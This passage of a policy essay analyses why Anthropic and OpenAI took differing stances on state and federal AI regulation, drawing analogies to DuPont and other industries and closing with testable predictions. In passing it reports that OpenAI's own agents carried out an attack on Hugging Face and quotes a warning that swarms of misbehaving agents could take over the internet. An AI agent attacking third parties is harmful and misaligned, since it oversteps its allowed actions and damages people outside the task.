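The wording each company wanted is harder to interpret. Anthropic's amendments weakened the bill by removing a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then gave the amended bill lukewarm support, as a firm might if it expected to be bound by the law. OpenAI argued that the national government should regulate frontier AI, but that government had no comparable law and was not close to passing one.

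The bill would have covered both companies, so the cost of complying doesn't obviously explain why they took different positions. Political donations were consistent with those positions. Anthropic helped fund opposition to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally donated to Leading the Future.

The most useful evidence comes from 2025, when the threat of regulation had receded. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, and President Trump had repealed his predecessor's order on AI. In March, OpenAI asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic opposed the proposed freeze on state laws that summer and then supported SB 53. When the threat returned in 2026, OpenAI offered to accept the duties in the state laws as part of a national standard that states could not exceed.

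OpenAI's record therefore fits tactical acceptance, while Anthropic's fits lasting support for regulation whose terms it can help write. The October draft is the main evidence against this reading of Anthropic. OpenAI may have changed its mind since June for a good reason. Its own agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, and that could change a company's views, as the discovery of the ozone hole changed DuPont's.

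### Where the analogy breaks down

AI developers warn about their own product in a way no earlier industry did. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. DuPont spent years disputing the evidence against CFCs, and the meatpackers insisted their meat was good. Reactor companies did warn Congress about ruinous accidents, but they were asking for a liability shield at the time. Some critics see the AI warnings as marketing, because a dangerous product sounds powerful, and this may be part of the explanation. But a warning like Amodei's would also help anyone who later sued Anthropic for carelessness, so it would be a strange choice for a company that cared only about profit.

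A company that warned about CFCs could hope to sell a different refrigerant, but AI companies have no substitute to sell, because their safer product is the same one developed more slowly.

Another difference is that Anthropic has reason to fear that officials would use a new power to punish it, whereas companies in earlier cases mostly feared the cost of obeying a rule. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over how the military could use its models. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026. In June, Amodei proposed a power to block models that would be limited to four kinds of risk, and he asked for safeguards against political favoritism, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026).

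This fear could explain why the October draft made it so hard to block a model. Hashim thought the bill was clearly the work of a company protecting itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously but thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first. The two explanations are hard to tell apart while the same administration is in power. Fear of the president also doesn't explain why the draft let evaluators certify themselves or stopped states from setting stricter rules.

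Employees are the other unusual influence. In July 2026, senior AI employees publicly asked the government to slow their industry down. Philip Morris worried about morale, but its staff made no such public request. Few people can do frontier AI work, so companies have to care what their employees think. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own strategy, so he has an incentive to believe it works. If he is right, competition for staff can push companies toward safety even when customers don't ask for it.

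### Predictions that could fail

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want a law that addresses fears about AI. The White House may resist. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's own proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Congress may well neither pass a strong law nor preempt the states. The following predictions are based on the motives that fit best.

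| If this happens | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption fails and a state passes a law stricter than Illinois's | OpenAI offers to accept the stricter duties nationwide in return for a ceiling | it backs a national law that leaves states free to go further |
| Preemption fails | Anthropic supports a stricter state bill and a federal bill without preemption during 2027 | it finds a reason to reject every such bill |
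| A bill gives the power to block models to an agency the president can't direct | Anthropic accepts fast action, with court review afterward | it asks for the same hurdles as in its October draft |
| A court orders a developer to pay enormous damages | at least one large developer besides OpenAI asks for a cap or a compliance defense | none does within a year |
| A strict national law passes | American developers ask for it to cover Chinese models used in the United States | they leave Chinese models alone |

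The prediction about OpenAI is the safest, because it would only have to repeat its offer of June 2026. Google probably belongs with OpenAI, though there is less evidence about it. The predictions about Anthropic are riskier. Anthropic has said it accepts preemption only in return for a strong national law, so it should find it easy to support a federal bill without preemption. If it hesitates, the critics of its October draft will have a much better case.

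Testing the prediction about blocking models would help distinguish fear of the president from commercial interest as reasons for the companies' positions. An independent agency removes most of the danger that an administration will punish a company it dislikes, but a blocked model would cost the company just as much.
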